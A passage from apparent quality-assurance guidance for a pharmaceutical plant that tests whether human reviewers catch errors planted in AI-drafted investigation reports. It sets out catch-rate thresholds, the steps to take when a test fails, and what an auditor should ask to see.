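It seems reasonable to pause use of the drafting tool whenever the measured catch rate is below the 80% limit, even without proof that the true rate is. Catching 45 of 60 errors, for example, isn't proof, since the interval reaches 84%. But waiting for proof means approving doubtful reports for another year, while a pause only slows the writing. Pauses will occasionally be unnecessary, because reviewers who catch 85% of errors will still score below 80% on a 60-error test about 11% of the time.

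A year is too long to wait to detect a sudden collapse in review, so the plant also needs an early warning. Reviewers who really catch 80% of errors will miss five or more out of ten only about 3% of the time, so five or more misses in a block of ten should be enough to stop.

The response has three parts:

- **Stop AI drafting for that type of document.** Investigators write the reports by hand, which is possible only if they have stayed in practice. Other document types can continue if their own results are good.
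- **Re-review what has already gone out.** This covers the AI-drafted reports approved since the last test that reviewers passed. Different people should check them against the source records. At 40 reports a week, three months comes to 520 reports and 390 hours at 45 minutes each. The plant can begin with the fifth that concern possible harm to patients, which takes 78 hours, and within those with batches that are still on sale. Corrections go in as dated amendments, and the quality unit decides whether any batch needs further action.
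- **Find the cause.** The results by type narrow the search. If reviewers miss only unsupported causes, the links may be leading to whole documents again. If they miss everything, the queue may have grown. The supplier may have changed the model, or the coordinator may have written harder errors.

Investigators can easily blame a missed omission on "reviewer error" and overlook a fault in the review process. The MHRA criticised a procedure that let staff record "personnel error" as a root cause without first making sure that they had not overlooked a fault in the process or system. A reviewer who missed an omission because she had 15 minutes and no checklist will probably miss the next one too, even after retraining, unless she gets more time and a checklist.

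Before restarting, the company needs evidence that the remedy worked. With 60 new planted errors, reviewers would have to catch at least 55 for the whole confidence interval for their catch rate to lie above 80%. Planting 60 errors at one a week would take more than a year, so the company could plant them faster for a couple of months and have a second person review every real AI draft in full during that time.

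### What an auditor should ask to see

An auditor may come from the company's head office, a customer or a regulator. She can learn most from things that are hard to prepare the day before:

- **The required detection rate for each document type, with the date when someone set it.** A limit dated after the results may have been chosen to fit them.
- **The numbers planted and caught, by type of error.** A single percentage could rest on eight errors, all of them misspelt names.
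- **The planted errors themselves.** She should read ten and judge whether they resemble mistakes that the tool makes. If reviewers catch nearly all of them year after year, she should ask when the coordinator last wrote new ones.
- **The register of test copies.** She can pick three, follow each one to its withdrawal, and search the official records for its planted wording.
- **The dates of model updates beside the dates of tests.** A good result from March is weak evidence about a model that arrived in June.
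- **Review hours beside the number of drafts.** If 40 reports a week went through in ten hours, she knows how long each one got.
- **The last failed test.** The file should show when AI drafting stopped, which reports people checked again and what they found.
- **One approved report of her own choosing.** The reviewer should be able to open the records and show what supports the cause, and how she knew that no other batch was affected.

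An auditor with time for only one document should ask for the list of planted errors that reviewers missed. A company that tests its reviewers honestly will almost certainly have such a list, and its managers should be able to explain what they changed after reading it.
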